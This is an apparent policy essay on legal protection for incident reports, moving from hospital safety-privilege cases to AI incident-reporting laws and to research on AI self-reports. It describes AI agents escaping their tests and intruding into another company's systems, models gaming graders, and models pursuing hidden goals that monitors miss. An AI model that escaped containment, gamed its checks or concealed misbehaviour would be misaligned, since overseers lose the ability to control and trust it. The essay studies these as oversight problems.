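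Two exclusions are meant to keep the underlying facts available. A patient's medical record, billing information and any other original record are never protected. Information that the hospital collects or keeps separately from its safety reporting system isn't protected either, even if the hospital sends a copy to a patient safety organisation. Senator Ted Kennedy told the Senate that the law should make staff feel secure in reporting errors without shielding people who had negligently harmed patients.

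The Act has kept evidence from regulators as well as from patients. In 2012 an Illinois appeals court stopped the state's professional regulator from obtaining the pharmacy chain Walgreens' reports of medication errors, because the company had prepared them for a patient safety organisation.

Some hospitals used the system to hide records they were legally required to keep. In guidance from May 2016, the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) described two methods. Some hospitals kept a required record only in the protected file, told regulators that this satisfied the rules, and then refused to show it to anyone. Others copied a required record into the protected file, destroyed the original, and claimed that the surviving copy was privileged. HHS said that a record prepared to meet a legal requirement remains an original record wherever the hospital keeps it.

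HHS's earlier rule had helped create the confusion. It let hospitals collect everything in the protected system and remove items they had to report, so that they wouldn't need to run two systems. The *Supplemental Brief* (2016), which asked the US Supreme Court to review a Kentucky ruling, objected that HHS had rewritten the privilege after the medical community had come to rely on it. The objection has some merit, because a nurse who wrote a frank report in 2014 could not have foreseen the guidance.

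### Hospitals that claimed too much

Kentucky's courts dealt with the problem for more than a decade. According to Horty Springer's *Tibbs v. Bunnell (Summary)*, a patient at the University of Kentucky Hospital died of complications from spinal surgery, and a surgical nurse wrote an event report later that day. The hospital's doctors argued that the report was protected because it was in the hospital's safety database. In 2014 the state's Supreme Court disagreed, but no majority agreed on a reason. Three judges thought information that state rules required the hospital to record could not become protected. The dissenters would have protected everything in the database until the hospital took it out, because they thought letting judges search the database would discourage hospitals from taking part.

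The Supreme Court of Kentucky took a middle position in *Baptist Health Richmond, Inc. v. Clouse* (2016), another case about a patient who died after surgery. If a hospital proves that it kept all the records the state requires, the judge has no reason to look inside the protected file, and the hospital's analysis stays private. If it can't prove this, the judge may examine the file in private and release the information that the required records usually contain.

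In 2022 Marietta Jones, a patient with liver disease, fell on her way to the bathroom in a Kentucky hospital while one caregiver was with her. The next day staff found that she had broken her hip. Her illness had left her confused, so she couldn't remember the fall, and her medical record didn't explain where or how it had happened. The hospital withheld its eight-page incident report from the day of the fall and its later 40-page root cause analysis, a study of what had gone wrong and how to prevent it.

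The trial judge ordered the hospital to release the incident report and the factual parts of the analysis. In *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. v. Kitchen* (2025), the Supreme Court of Kentucky upheld the order for the incident report but not for the analysis. State rules required the hospital to track incidents, and its own policy required staff to report a fall before the end of the shift, so the incident report was an ordinary record. The whole analysis was privileged because the Act makes no exception for facts inside a protected document. The court noted that Jones could still look for those facts in other documents or by questioning witnesses.

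Jones needed those eight pages because she couldn't describe the accident herself. If no rule had required an incident report, she would have had to rely on the caregiver's memory. The protection the ruling gives patients therefore depends on which records the state requires. A speaker at a Kentucky Bar Association event called the exception for mandatory records "questionable", so its limits may still be disputed.

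Florida's voters went further than Kentucky's regulators in 2004, when more than 80% backed Amendment 7, which gives patients a constitutional right to hospital records about harmful incidents, including those involving other patients. Jean Charles, whose sister Marie suffered a severe neurological injury, used the amendment to ask a Jacksonville hospital for such records going back three years before Marie's treatment. The hospital produced its mandatory reports to the state and two internal reports about Marie, but withheld other internal reports it had placed in its protected system.

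An appeals court sided with the hospital because the reports existed only in that system. The Supreme Court of Florida reversed the decision in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc* (2017), reasoning that state law required hospitals to keep reports of harmful incidents and that a hospital couldn't make them secret by choosing where to file them. The two sides had settled just before the hearing, and WUSF (2017), a Florida public radio station, reported that two dissenting judges thought the court should not have ruled.

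The hospital then asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether a state could override Congress's definition in this way. Baker Donelson's *Peer Review Not Protected* reports that the court declined to hear the case in October 2017. The question was fair, because if a state required hospitals to record every opinion about every error, the federal privilege would protect almost nothing there. Kentucky's approach handles this problem better because it separates what a mandatory report usually contains from the analysis that follows.

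### Whether the medical privilege works

Supporters of the privilege rely mainly on its logic, and neither of the two cited here provides measurements. Thro, Butler and colleagues (2015), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, argued on behalf of the doctors in *Tibbs* that Congress had offered the privilege to persuade hospitals to take part. Parks, writing for the American Medical Association, warned that the Florida ruling could stifle the sharing of incident reports.

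The available studies give only indirect answers. Susan Scheutzow's *State Medical Peer Review* (1999) compared states and found no sign that stronger legal protection for doctors' reviews of colleagues led to more of the disciplinary actions that hospitals report to a national database. But doctors can discuss an error frankly without disciplining anyone, so this measure could have missed an improvement in candour. The study also predates the Patient Safety Act.

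Liability may not be the main reason that staff fail to report. In a 2012 study, HHS's inspector general examined the records of Medicare patients from October 2008, around the time the first patient safety organisations opened. Hospitals' reporting systems had missed about 86% of the events that harmed these patients. Staff had not recognised most of the missed events as something to report. A privilege doesn't help if a nurse doesn't realise that an event should be reported, just as it would have done little to help the OpenAI team that saw the message board in May.

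A later survey by the inspector general, published in 2019, found that 59% of American acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation and that nearly all of those found it valuable. This suggests that the scheme is useful, although the hospitals that join probably expect to benefit. The survey also couldn't separate the value of secrecy from the value of the advice.

Some evidence suggests that openness exposes hospitals to fewer claims than they fear. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan too, so the programme may not explain the whole drop. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor who surveyed and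 interviewed hospital staff responsible for safety, reported in 2013 that lawsuits had revealed errors that hospitals' own systems had missed. A privilege that discourages lawsuits could therefore deprive hospitals of some safety information.

Researchers could use the *Charles* ruling to test the American Medical Association's warning. If losing the privilege stifles reporting, Florida hospitals' reports to patient safety organisations should be fewer and vaguer after January 2017 than those from hospitals in states whose courts had not narrowed the privilege.

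Because the evidence is so limited, I'd give AI developers a privilege only for a review's discussion of causes, blame and possible remedies, which they might otherwise never write. A developer would first have to write a short factual account of what the agent did, when, and which systems it reached. That account would stay outside the protected file, like the eight pages about Jones's fall. Logs, alerts, network settings and the agent's written reasoning should stay outside too. A developer could still write an account that misleads by omission, so one that conceals a known fact should lose the privilege for the whole review.

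### What the injured company could still obtain

The company whose system the agent entered would lose something different under each of these protections. The table shows these losses as if Congress had extended the NTSB and Patient Safety Act rules to AI, which it has not done.

| Shield | What the injured company would lose | What it could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 407 | The corrected network rule, as proof of fault | The same correction, if the developer claims that nothing better was possible |
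| NTSB rule | The official finding on the cause, in court | The investigators' factual report and its own expert |
| Lawyer-client privilege and work product | What staff told the lawyers, and most of the lawyers' notes | Reports that the developer would have written anyway |
| Patient Safety Act rule | The whole protected analysis, including its facts | Original records and any mandatory report |

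None of the four lets the developer withhold its server logs, but the greater danger is that the logs will no longer exist. A company that expects a lawsuit has a duty to preserve relevant evidence, and a court can penalise it for failing to. If the developer claims that its report is work product, it is saying that it wrote the report because it expected a lawsuit, which contradicts any claim that it didn't expect one. The injured company's lawyers should compare the date of the work-product claim with the date when the logs disappeared.

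The eight people who knew about the intrusion can also testify. Under oath, the engineer would have to describe the transcripts she read, and her friend would have to explain how he set the network rule. Each could refuse to repeat a conversation with the company's lawyers about legal advice. A trial might not start for two years, and by then the witnesses may remember little about an overnight test. The injured company would therefore want to question them early.

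If the developer writes an incident report after every failed test, the injured company can probably obtain the misleading draft, because the developer would have written it even if nobody had expected a lawsuit. Sending an existing document to the developer's lawyers doesn't make it privileged, but the lawyers' comments on it may be privileged, and so may a new version written to get their advice.

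An earlier draft could be more useful to the injured company than the final one. If a colleague's first notes mentioned the agent's search for a way out and the next draft didn't, the injured company could ask who removed the mention and why. If a lawyer had suggested the change, it might not learn the answer unless it could persuade the judge that the lawyer's client was using the advice to commit a crime or fraud.

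But the injured company can demand all this only if it knows it has a reason to sue. In the hypothetical case, nobody has told it that an agent entered its system.

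## Company incident reports to regulators: secrecy and limits on use

A law can require the developer to tell a regulator about the intrusion, even if the company whose system the agent entered never finds out. The law must also specify what officials may do with the report. The developer has a reason to write as little as the law allows if officials can use the report to impose a fine, but if nobody can use it against the developer, filing may become an easy way to escape the consequences of the failure.

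### What a developer must report, and how soon

Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the state code, the report to the Office must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, none of which requires the developer to explain the cause.

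New York's RAISE Act sets a deadline of 72 hours and sends reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Developers can show that they comply by signing and following the voluntary Code of Practice, which gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Under a separate article of the Act, reports about high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, go to national authorities.

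The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would create a similar duty nationwide. A frontier developer would report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Large developers would also send a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

California treats a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require death or injury, so an agent that escapes its test and harms nobody might qualify, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control".

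The Hugging Face incident shows how much a reporting deadline depends on when the reporting period starts. The table compares a start date of 5 July 2026, when OpenAI's responders found that agents controlled its package store, with one of 20 July, when they found Hugging Face's credentials. It assumes that all four sets of rules were in force and required a report of each event.

| Rule | Deadline | Report due if the clock started on 5 July | Report due if it started on 20 July |
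|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 20 July | 4 August |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 8 July | 23 July |
| EU Code of Practice, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 10 July | 25 July |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | 8 July | 23 July |

OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, before any of the dates in the last column, so a deadline that ran from the discovery of the credentials would have changed little. If the deadlines had run from 5 July, two of the American rules and the European code would have required a report before the break-in began on 11 July. California's rule would not have, and under its definition the event probably never required a report, because nobody was hurt. The AI Act's exemption for research and testing may also have covered the event.

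An early report helps only if an official understands it and acts. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of a very large developer after an incident. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model, but only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, defined by the same casualty and damage thresholds that California uses. Agents taking over a package store would probably not have met that standard.

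The FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53 both cap the penalty for failing to report at $1 million per violation, but the FRONTIER Act counts each day as a separate violation. In the earlier example of a developer facing $15 million in lawsuits, the fine for concealment had to reach $135 million before reporting made financial sense. Daily fines under the FRONTIER Act could reach that figure after 135 days. California's fine would be far too small to make reporting worthwhile, unless an employee who reported the failure to file made discovery much more likely.

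### Who may read the report

SB 53 exempts developers' incident reports from California's public-records law, so the Office of Emergency Services can refuse to give them to a journalist. The exemption does not make the reports privileged. A company injured in an incident can sue and request the developer's copy of the report, and nothing in the incident-reporting section stops a court from ordering the developer to hand it over. The section also does not stop the state from using the report to fine the developer.

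The FRONTIER Act does not specifically exempt incident reports from federal records requests. Its exemption covers only documents that officials receive under the part of the bill that has licensed outside organisations assess very large developers, and incident reports are submitted under another part. The general federal exemption for confidential business information would protect much of their content, but officials might have to defend each refusal. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the reports, and the bill does not say whether their copies would be exempt from their own states' records laws. This looks more like an oversight than a decision to publish, because the bill elsewhere calls the reports confidential.

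| | Public-records exemption | Sharing between agencies | Limit on use in enforcement or lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | With the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and suitable state agencies | None in the incident-reporting section |
| FRONTIER Act | None specific to incident reports | With state attorneys general who opt in; federal staff need a specific reason for access | None |
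| EU AI Act | No blanket exemption, but officials must protect trade secrets | Authorities may exchange information and issue warnings | None for serious-incident reports |
| US cyber-incident law of 2022 | Yes, from federal, state and local requests | With federal agencies, for listed purposes | Yes, for both |

As with employees' reports, California's officials must consider the risks of sharing an incident report but don't have to consider the risk of withholding it. The list of possible recipients also leaves out the person or company that the incident harmed, and the FRONTIER Act does not require anyone to warn them. In the hypothetical case, the developer could file on time and the regulator could read the report, but the other company would still not know to check its servers.

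### A strong restriction: the cyber-incident law of 2022

None of the AI rules bars officials from using a report against the company that files it, but the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) does. Under that act, organisations such as power companies and hospitals would report serious cyberattacks to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24.

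Suppose attackers enter a power company's network through an account that the company should have closed years ago. The company reports this to CISA, and the state's energy regulator hears of it. The Act forbids federal, state and local governments to regulate the company, including by fining it, on the basis of information obtained solely through the report. The regulator can still impose a fine if it finds the old account in its own inspection, because the fine would not then depend on the report. The ban has an exception for regulators that accept a report to CISA as meeting their own reporting rules.

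The case is harder when the report prompted the inspection. The aviation rule on pilots' reports to NASA also covers information derived from them, but CIRCIA's ban on regulatory use doesn't mention derived information. Courts would have to decide whether the ban covers what the inspectors find. The regulator could argue that an inspection produces new information, while the company could reply that sending the inspectors was itself a use of the report.

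The Act is clearer about litigation. Nobody may demand the report in discovery or use it in a court or regulatory proceeding. The same protection covers drafts, emails and other records, but only if the company created them for the sole purpose of preparing the report. Customers who lost power could therefore obtain the login records, and they could obtain the security team's analysis if the team had also written it to repair the network. Because of the word "sole", a company cannot hide an ordinary investigation by attaching it to a report, as some hospitals did under the Patient Safety Act.

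CIRCIA also bars lawsuits based solely on the filing of a report, so customers can't sue the company for telling CISA about the attack, but they can sue it for leaving the account open. Filing doesn't waive any privilege the company already had. A similar clause in an AI law would remove one reason for Eichen and colleagues' advice to tell regulators as little as possible.

A company loses much of this protection if it doesn't report. CISA can ask it for information, issue a subpoena if it doesn't answer within 72 hours, and ask the Justice Department to enforce the subpoena in court. If the answers suggest grounds for a prosecution or a regulatory penalty, CISA may pass them to the responsible officials, who may use them for that purpose. A company that expects CISA to find out about an incident is therefore better off reporting it.

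The Act leaves CISA to define which organisations and incidents it covers, and nobody has to file until a final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed Congress's October 2025 deadline, and moved its target to May 2026. Even on that schedule, the Act would have produced too few reports by now to show whether the restriction makes companies report more candidly.

### When the company that reports caused the harm

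CIRCIA mainly protects victims. A power company that reports a cyberattack may have been careless, but someone else attacked it, and the Act lets officials use its report to prosecute the attackers. In an AI incident, the company that reports may be the source of the attack. In July 2026, for example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's.

This weakens the case for copying CIRCIA. Restricting a victim's report takes little from anyone else, because the victim usually bears most of the damage, but restricting a report by the company that caused the harm can keep evidence from the people harmed. In the hypothetical case, the affected company doesn't know which agent entered its system or when, and the developer's report may be the only document that shows where to look.

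The restriction would also achieve less in AI than it seems to. When a law already requires a report, a company that files nothing breaks the law, so protection is mainly useful for getting more detail. California's four required items contain very little detail. An AI law could require the basic facts in a section that officials and courts could use: the time, the model, the systems it reached, the harm so far, and where the company has stored the logs. The company could then add its view of the causes in a separate section, under CIRCIA's limits.

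A lawyer would still write the mandatory section cautiously, but a company has less room to be vague when it must name the systems the agent reached than when it must give only a plain statement. The FRONTIER Act forbids developers to knowingly mislead readers in the reports they publish about new models, but that clause does not cover incident reports. A developer that called an agent's escape a configuration error could instead be prosecuted under the general federal law against lying to a government agency, but prosecutors would have to prove that it lied knowingly. Extending the bill's clause to incident reports would give the Justice Department an easier civil case.

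### What yearly totals reveal and hide

Some of what a developer reports should stay secret for a while. A description of how an agent got out of its test could help an attacker if other companies use the same software and have not fixed the flaw. A regulator can withhold that description and still tell the public that agents escaped through a shared package store, how many companies were affected and whether they have fixed the flaw.

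California requires yearly summaries of incidents, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same. According to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the Office of Emergency Services' first report to the Legislature is due on 1 January 2027 and must contain "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents the office has reviewed. The FRONTIER Act's summaries would begin a year later and go to Congress and the President, but the bill doesn't require anyone to publish them. CIRCIA goes further by requiring CISA to publish anonymised findings every quarter.

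In July, just after an AI system broke out of its developer's tests, Congresswoman Erin Houchin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called this "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Under her own bill it might have stayed there, because the developer's report would have been confidential and Congress would have received only a line in an anonymous summary. The public heard about the incident, an intrusion into Hugging Face, because the victim announced it.

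Incident totals can hide the most useful pattern. Suppose a yearly summary lists 12 incidents. They might be unrelated accidents at six companies, or nine of them might be cases where one company let agents escape through the same vulnerability. The second case would justify an inspection, but neither the Legislature nor a customer choosing between developers could tell from the total which had happened.

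Anonymity doesn't work well with so few frontier developers. If only two companies file reports and the published total is 12 incidents, a company that had three of them can work out that its rival had nine, while the public can't.

Summaries under the FRONTIER Act would contain even less detail. California's office must leave out information that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The federal bill adds "risk-prevention mechanisms" to that list. A developer could argue that any account of a failed safeguard would compromise such a mechanism, so the summaries could omit the information Congress would most want.

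The regulator could make its summaries more useful with little extra disclosure. For each type of incident, it could publish the number of repeats at the same company, the average delay between the event and the report, and the share of harmed outsiders who had received a warning. It could also name the company once the flaw was fixed, or after a year if it wasn't. The one-year limit would stop a company from staying anonymous by leaving the flaw unfixed.

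### The fight over replacing state laws

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would also preempt states' own reporting schemes by forbidding states to adopt or enforce rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning incident reports, audits or the disclosure of catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets.

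The bill's use of the word "new" could lead to a lawsuit. SB 53 was already in force when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July, so California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new. The sponsors evidently meant to count them as new, but a judge would start with the bill's text.

Supporters of federal preemption want a single standard. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, told a panel in December that differing state rules and definitions burden companies that operate nationwide. An engineer who has just found an escaped agent should probably not have to compare three reporting forms. CCIA also estimates that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's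 *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The figure also covers all kinds of state AI laws, and incident reports from a handful of frontier developers can account for very little of it. Schruers's concern for small businesses also carries little weight here, because none of these reporting rules applies to them.

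The better argument for the bill is that it is stronger than California's law in some ways. Its deadline is shorter, it covers a loss of control that injures nobody, and attorneys general who opt in can sue developers that don't report.

Opponents don't want Congress to remove rules that already work before replacements exist. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that under an earlier federal proposal, state law could disappear before the federal system could function. The FRONTIER Act has a smaller version of this gap. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a way to file reports, but the bill doesn't delay the start of Section 9. For up to six months, developers might have no state duty to report and nowhere to send a federal report.

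Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued on the same panel as Schruers that Congress should match the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. His bill would have required large developers to report safety incidents to Utah within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it.

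California has already found a way to avoid duplicate reports without preemption. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then follow the federal rule instead, even if it requires no report to California. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California law, and if the federal government weakens the rule, the state must withdraw the designation. Companies can therefore file one report, and California can still enforce the duty. They would still face different definitions of an incident if other states chose their own.

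The FRONTIER Act may be moving in this direction. On 19 November Trahan released a new summary that replaces Section 9 with "floor preemption", which would let more protective state laws survive. The sponsors have not released the full text. Much will depend on who compares the laws and how. California's SB 53 has a weaker reporting deadline than the federal bill (15 days rather than 72 hours), but its yearly summaries have fewer exclusions. A court that compared the laws as a whole might strike down SB 53's reporting rules, while one that compared them clause by clause might keep some of them.

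The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and saw a chance of a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Like the whistleblower bill, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January.

#### The Anthropic draft

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic was showing lawmakers its own draft federal bill, and the company confirmed this the same day. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, which summarises Politico's report, the bill would require critical safety incidents to be reported to the Commerce Department and would override state and local rules on incident reports, audits and risk disclosures. Under the draft, officials could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge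 in Washington that it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe.

Anthropic's spokesperson told AFP that the draft would let the government block dangerous deployments and require developers to test their most powerful models, publish findings, accept independent evaluation and maintain strong security. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* quotes the company's view from June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". This fits its record in 2025, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws and the company supported SB 53 in September while saying it would prefer federal rules.

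The dispute is therefore about whether the draft is strong enough to justify overriding state laws. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects the early reactions, though Mowshowitz had not yet read the draft. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said that its reporting timelines and treatment of internal use were weaker than those in some existing state laws. He also quoted Anthropic's framework from June, which said that Congress should not override the states unless federal law met or exceeded the framework's strongest measures. Bores has an obvious interest in preserving his own law, but he judged the draft by a test that Anthropic had proposed.

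Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI was kinder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable". He credited Anthropic with proposing more than other frontier developers had, though he thought the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He suggested the draft's limits on emergency shutdowns might make sense to someone who didn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. Anthropic has reason for such distrust, since the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

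That concern doesn't justify overriding state incident reporting, and may even be a reason to keep it. If only the Commerce Department receives reports, an administration can ignore the failures of a developer it favours and pursue every minor slip by one it dislikes. A second recipient makes both harder, and the FRONTIER Act at least provides one by letting state attorneys general opt in. The draft might also change. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes it as early and private, and as one of several proposals before Congress.

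### Clauses that would block oversight

The wording of a reporting law can extend protection from the report to the failure it describes. Suppose a bill said, "No agency may take enforcement action concerning an incident that a developer has reported." If the developer in the hypothetical case filed on time, no agency could fine it for leaving the network open, even if an inspector later found the faulty rule without reading the report. CIRCIA avoids this by banning only the use of information that officials obtained solely through the report.

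Even a narrower ban can block use of the underlying facts if it also covers anything "derived from" a report. A developer could attach every log it had and then claim that any later use of those logs derived from the filing. The regulator would have to prove where each piece of evidence came from, which could take years with a record as large as the one behind the agents' message board. The remedy is to state that records the company created for any other purpose remain usable, even if it attached them to the report.

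Rules against sharing reports can also do damage. Hugging Face and OpenAI each had only part of the evidence about the July break-in until they compared what they had. If they had reported to different agencies, and the law had forbidden those agencies to talk to each other, neither agency could have put the evidence together. The FRONTIER Act limits access to people with a "specific need to know", which a cautious official might read as excluding other regulators and foreign governments. A better clause would let officials share a report with any authority responsible for the people or systems affected, and would hold every recipient to the same limits on its use. It would also require someone to warn the victim.

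Lawmakers should also not grant a company immunity just for filing a report. California's form would take a few minutes to complete, and if completing it removed all liability, a developer would have little financial reason to isolate its tests. Any leniency should depend on whether the company then takes steps such as preserving the logs, warning the people harmed and fixing the fault.

The FRONTIER Act gives developers no such immunity, but it gives something close to it to the organisations that would assess them. A licensed assessor would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless victims proved by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct had caused deaths or serious injuries. An assessor that had met its obligations under the bill could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. There is a case for some protection, because few organisations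 could insure against a billion-dollar disaster, and there might be no applicants for licences without it. People harmed by the model could also still sue the developer. But an assessor that carelessly overlooked an open network would risk only its licence. Capping damages instead of granting immunity would keep the work insurable while still making assessors pay for carelessness.

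## AI systems as sources of reports

The engineer in the hypothetical case learned of the intrusion by reading the transcript of an overnight test. Hours earlier, the agent had written in its working notes that it was looking for a way out. A developer could train an agent to flag such a passage to someone, and several research groups have tried. Models have also reported the people and companies they were working for, without their developers intending it. Self-reports and reports about people need different rules, because a false confession mostly wastes a reviewer's time, while a false accusation can end someone's career.

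### Confessions

Developers train models partly by trial and error. The model answers a question, a grading program scores the answer, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. No grader is perfect, so a model can learn to exploit its flaws instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to get models to admit when they haven't followed instructions. The model first answers as usual, then receives a request for a confession, a second document in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubtful judgement calls. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the score for the answer.

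In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model could not count reliably as it wrote, so it put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to make the letter look correct. The first sentence, labelled 12, has 11 words. In its confession, the model admitted that it had not kept to the requested lengths.

OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, rule-breaking and invented facts. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of breaches it left unconfessed depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be about 9% if it broke them in half of all cases, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

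According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not recognise its own mistake. Hospital staff missed most harmful events for much the same reason.

A more revealing experiment used a deliberately weak grader for both answers and confessions. The model learned to fool the grader with its answers, which scored higher while their accuracy fell. Its confessions, however, became more honest, and by the end of training it admitted nearly all its breaches. OpenAI's explanation is that a true account backed by evidence is easier to write than a coherent false one.

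*Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that honesty may be the easiest course today because models are bad at predicting which false statements will go undetected. A more capable model might write that everything was fine, and checking that claim would be as hard as checking the original answer. The weak-grader experiment is evidence against this for one model, trained with little computing power. It does not show what a model would do if it could predict its grader well.

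OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and says it reveals bad behaviour but does not prevent it. The confessions still worked when the model wrote no working notes before answering, so they might give overseers something to read if developers adopt the designs Balesni and Korbak warned about, in which models write down less of their reasoning.

### Why an admission must not lower the score

Suppose that an honest but failed attempt at a task scores 2 points and an undetected cheat scores 10. The grader catches one cheat in ten and gives it nothing, so cheating scores 9 on average. If the developer also deducts all the points whenever the model admits to cheating, a model that cheats scores 0 if it admits it and still averages 9 if it doesn't.

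Training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more common, so the model will tend to cheat and keep quiet about it, even if it does not fear punishment or intend to deceive anyone. Kaplow and Shavell's inequality predicts the same result, because the penalty after reporting is 10 points and the expected penalty for silence is only 1.

Under OpenAI's method, cheating scores 9 on average whatever the confession says. The confession is scored separately for honesty, so an honest one always scores higher than a dishonest one, provided its grader can tell them apart. Cheating is no more attractive than before, because the chance of getting caught has not changed. The method therefore avoids the main drawback of leniency for companies, which can make breaking the rules cheaper.

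In the terms used for human reports, a confession has a use restriction rather than immunity. The developer may read it, investigate it, repair the faulty test or withdraw the model, but may not use it to score the answer. If the ordinary grader detects the cheating without the confession, the answer still loses points. Similarly, the aviation rule lets the FAA use a radar recording but not the pilot's report to NASA.

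OpenAI's researchers, quoted by Willison (2026), liken confessions to an "anonymous tip line" that rewards a model for turning itself in and lets it keep whatever it gained by cheating. The comparison is fair about the reward but wrong about the anonymity, because the developer knows which model wrote the confession and which answer it concerns. Without that information, the developer would lose most of the benefit.

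Arlen and Kraakman doubted that officials who had read a company's report could ignore it. A developer can settle that doubt more easily, because the training software either counts the confession in the answer's score or does not. But the restriction can still fail when the developer chooses which version of a model to release. If it trains five versions and releases the one that confessed least, it may have chosen the best-behaved version or the least candid one. Doing this repeatedly will favour models that admit little, even though no confession ever lowered an answer's score. To avoid this, the developer could choose between versions by checking a sample of their work directly, and use the confessions only to find faults.

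### Other training for self-reports

A month before OpenAI's work appeared, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) showed in *Spilling the Beans* that a much simpler exercise could have a similar effect. They wrote 385 school-level questions and trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on a correct and a wrong answer to each, both followed by the model's truthful statement of whether it had answered correctly.

The researchers next gave the model long tasks with a hidden goal and told it to keep the goal secret. In one, the model organised a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside email address. When asked afterwards, the untrained model always denied having a hidden goal. The trained model almost always admitted it, and falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of the runs without a hidden goal. It scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed goals and false admissions, while the untrained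 model scored 0.

Admitting that a hidden goal exists is easier than describing it. Across four tasks, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its hidden goals. Asking the model whether it had done harm worked less well than asking about hidden goals, partly because some goals, such as booking needlessly expensive flights, were not obviously harmful. The model still carried out its hidden tasks about as often as before.

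An overseer who relies on questioning learns of misbehaviour only after the task is over. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to raise an alert while misbehaving. They created practice runs in 45 simulated settings, where they instructed an agent to pursue a hidden side task. They then inserted a call to a reporting tool beside each action that served the hidden task, and trained models on about 400 pairs of runs.

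They then counted how often an agent completed its hidden task undetected in 15 test settings that the training had not covered. The rate fell from 56% to 6% for GPT-4.1, from 41% to 9% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and from 33% to 14% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. The agents raised almost no false alerts on innocent runs.

Lee and colleagues compared these alerts with a monitor, a second AI model that reads the agent's actions. Even when set to wrongly flag 5% of innocent runs, the monitor missed 38% to 46% of the attacks that the agents themselves reported. From outside, a single action in an attack, such as choosing an expensive flight, can look like ordinary work. Monitors did as well or better when individual actions were plainly suspicious. Each method failed against some attempts to evade it, and the two worked best together.

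Training agents to refuse or ignore hidden instructions also reduced attacks, but after GPT-4.1 was trained to ignore them, it followed legitimate instructions only 4% of the time, down from 97%. Training an agent to add a report leaves the rest of its behaviour mostly unchanged, which makes this approach easier for a developer to adopt.

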